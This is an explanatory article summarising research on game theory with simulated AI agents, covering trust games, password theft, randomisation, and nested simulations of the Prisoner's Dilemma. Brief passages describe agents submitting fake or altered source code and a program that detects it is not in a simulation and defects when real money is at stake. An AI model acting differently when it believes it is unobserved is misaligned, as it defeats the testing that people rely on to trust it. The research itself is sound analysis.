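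Simulation can also harm both players by removing privacy. Suppose the first player proposes a joint business, and each gains 100 if the second agrees. The second player then protects their share with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the first player has no realistic chance of guessing it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail. With simulation, the first player can learn the password and steal the money, which raises their payoff to 200 and leaves the second player with −10. Since stealing brings an extra 100, the first player profits from any simulation that costs less than that. The second player foresees the theft and rejects the business, so both lose the 100 they would have gained.

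In some other games, both players benefit only if the price of simulation is moderate. If simulation is free, the simulator gets so much of the gain that the simulated player drops out. If it is too expensive, the simulated player gets so much that the simulator drops out.

These results assume that the simulation predicts the other player's move perfectly, even when that player chooses at random. In practice, the other player could also supply fake source code or change the code afterward, so Alice would have to check that the AI managing her money was the one she tested.

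### Players with unpredictable coin tosses

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a simulation can foresee random choices. Suppose a robot playing rock-paper-scissors picks each move with probability 1/3, using randomness that nobody can predict. A simulation then reveals only the three probabilities, which don't help an opponent beat the robot.

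In a simple trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she agrees and the robot cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, it takes her $100,000. For $2,000, Alice can simulate the robot and learn the probability q that it will cooperate. Lending then has an expected value of 20q − 100(1 − q), or 120q − 100, in thousands of dollars. This is positive when q is above 5/6, or about 83.3%.

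Bob might plan to submit a robot that always cooperates. But a robot that cooperates 99% of the time would be more profitable, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. By the same reasoning, Bob would lower the rate to 83.3%, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. She would then be out the $2,000 she spent on the simulation. She foresees this and never pays for one. Bob therefore has no reason to submit anything but a robot that always defects, so Alice walks away.

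Giving Alice a safer alternative changes the result. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, by secretly registering her business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. The robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
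| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust is worth 35q − 25 to Alice. Full trust is worth 120q − 100, which is at least as good only if q is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob's robot cooperates less often than that, Alice switches to partial trust and Bob earns less. Bob therefore does best with a robot that cooperates at exactly the threshold rate, which leaves Alice with an average profit of about $5,900 before the cost of the simulation.

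In one equilibrium, Bob submits this robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partially without simulating it. If a simulation reveals the usual robot, she trusts it fully, and if it reveals the defecting one, she walks away. On average, Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

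This works only because the robot can't see how much Alice trusts it. If it could, Bob would program it to defect whenever she chose partial trust. Partial trust would then be useless to her, and he could again lower the cooperation rate under full trust to 83.3%. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, a simulation that reveals only the simulated player's probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both. The simulated player can make every other option so unattractive that the simulator gets no more than it could have guaranteed itself without simulating, so it has no reason to pay for the simulation. The simplest trust game is an example, because the robot acts after Alice has handed over the money.

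If the simulated player in the password game generates the password using randomness the simulator can't predict, a simulation doesn't reveal it and the joint business can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues construct games of this kind in which the weaker form of simulation benefits both players and the stronger form doesn't. They also prove that the weaker form can help players who need both to trust each other and to coordinate on a joint plan.

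However, no quick test will cover every game. Deciding whether simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they already had is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for many of those problems. The proof uses games in which simulation certainly leads to a good outcome, but which may already have an equally good one without it. Deciding whether that other outcome exists is known to be NP-hard, so deciding whether simulation adds anything is NP-hard too. The result concerns games in general, and people can still analyse a small game like Alice's by hand.

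### Watching a simulation of yourselves

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik and colleagues consider players who watch a single simulation together. Two AI agents are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. A device simulates both of them playing it and shows them the result. They then make their real choices, and only those earn points. The simulated agents have shared preferences, so they care only about the real points.

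Simulating the other player doesn't help agents cooperate if the simulated agents see no simulation themselves. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that their opponent can't react to what they do, so they defect. The simulated agents can foresee this, so they gain nothing by cooperating either.

The device therefore has to put the simulated agents in exactly the same situation as the real ones, with a device of their own. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each device runs a simulation with probability p and does not run one with probability 1 − p. For example, the devices might run two simulations, one inside the other, before the third device does not run one.

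1. The innermost pair learns that its device has refused, and chooses.
2. The middle pair watches this and chooses.
3. The real pair watches both earlier choices and chooses, and its choices determine the points.

An agent knows how many simulations it has watched, but it doesn't know whether anyone is watching it.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game over and over with discounting, where each round counts for less than the one before. Number the pairs from the innermost outwards, starting at 0. Pair t is the real one if the devices run exactly t simulations, which has probability pᵗ(1 − p). In a repeated game where each round counts p times as much as the previous one, round t has weight pᵗ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − p), so round t makes up a share pᵗ(1 − p) of the total. Pair t has also seen exactly what players in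 round t of the repeated game would have seen, namely t earlier pairs of choices. Any two strategies therefore earn the same on average in both games:

(1 − p) × (u₀ + p × u₁ + p² × u₂ + …)

where uₜ is the average payoff from the choices at step t.

It follows that a strategy that sustains cooperation in repeated games also works here. Under "grim trigger", an agent cooperates if everyone it has watched cooperated, and defects if anyone defected. If both agents follow it, each gets 3. Suppose one of them defects after watching only cooperation. With probability 1 − p it is real and gets 5. With probability p it is in a simulation, and everyone who watches it, including the real pair, will defect, so the real payoff is 1. Cooperating is at least as good if

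3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + 1 × p

which simplifies to 4p ≥ 2, so p has to be at least 1/2. Defecting gains 2 points if the agent is real and loses 2 if it isn't, so the agent needs to think it at least as likely that it is in a simulation as that it is real. When p is exactly 1/2, the devices run only one simulation on average. In general, if T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, p has to be at least (T − R)/(T − P).

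The agent's credence that it is in a simulation is p, and the dispute between thirding and halfing hardly matters here. Unlike Sleeping Beauty, the agent can't face the same decision twice, because only one pair can have watched any given number of simulations. Kovarik and colleagues show that thirding and one common form of halfing therefore give the same credences, although another form of halfing gives different ones.

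The agents also don't need to resolve Newcomb's problem. Cooperating with an exact copy because it will choose as you do requires EDT, FDT or a similar decision theory. Here, the real agents see an agent's choice in a simulation and respond to it. Because the choice causes their response, a CDT agent has the same reason to cooperate.

The equivalence also carries over the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and if p is high enough, so is almost any division of the gains that gives each player more than the other could hold them to. For example, one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other let it defect unpunished whenever the number of simulations they had watched was a multiple of ten. With p at 0.99, the victim would get about 2.7 points by giving in, and the extortionist about 3.2. Defecting instead would leave the victim with little more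 than 1 point. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if they all expect to gain from it, but this wouldn't protect the victim here, because it would get only 1 point without the device.

A known limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the devices can run at most 50 simulations. An agent who has watched 50 knows that it is real and defects. An agent who has watched 49 knows that anyone watching it will defect anyway, so it also defects, and the same reasoning applies at each lower count, down to the innermost pair. Some other games allow cooperation even with a fixed limit, as they do when people play them a fixed number of times.

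The results also depend on the agents being unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues argue that at least some AI agents can be put in this position, because a program receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulation can supply the same bits. In their clearest example, Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did too. Each authorises a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each also writes a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs an amount, and Cecile runs the nested simulations on her own computer. Unless her computer has a security flaw, neither program can tell whether its output will move real money. If the programs instead had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts and send the money themselves, Cecile would need to build convincing replicas of both banks' systems, and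 a program that detected any difference could safely defect when the money was real.
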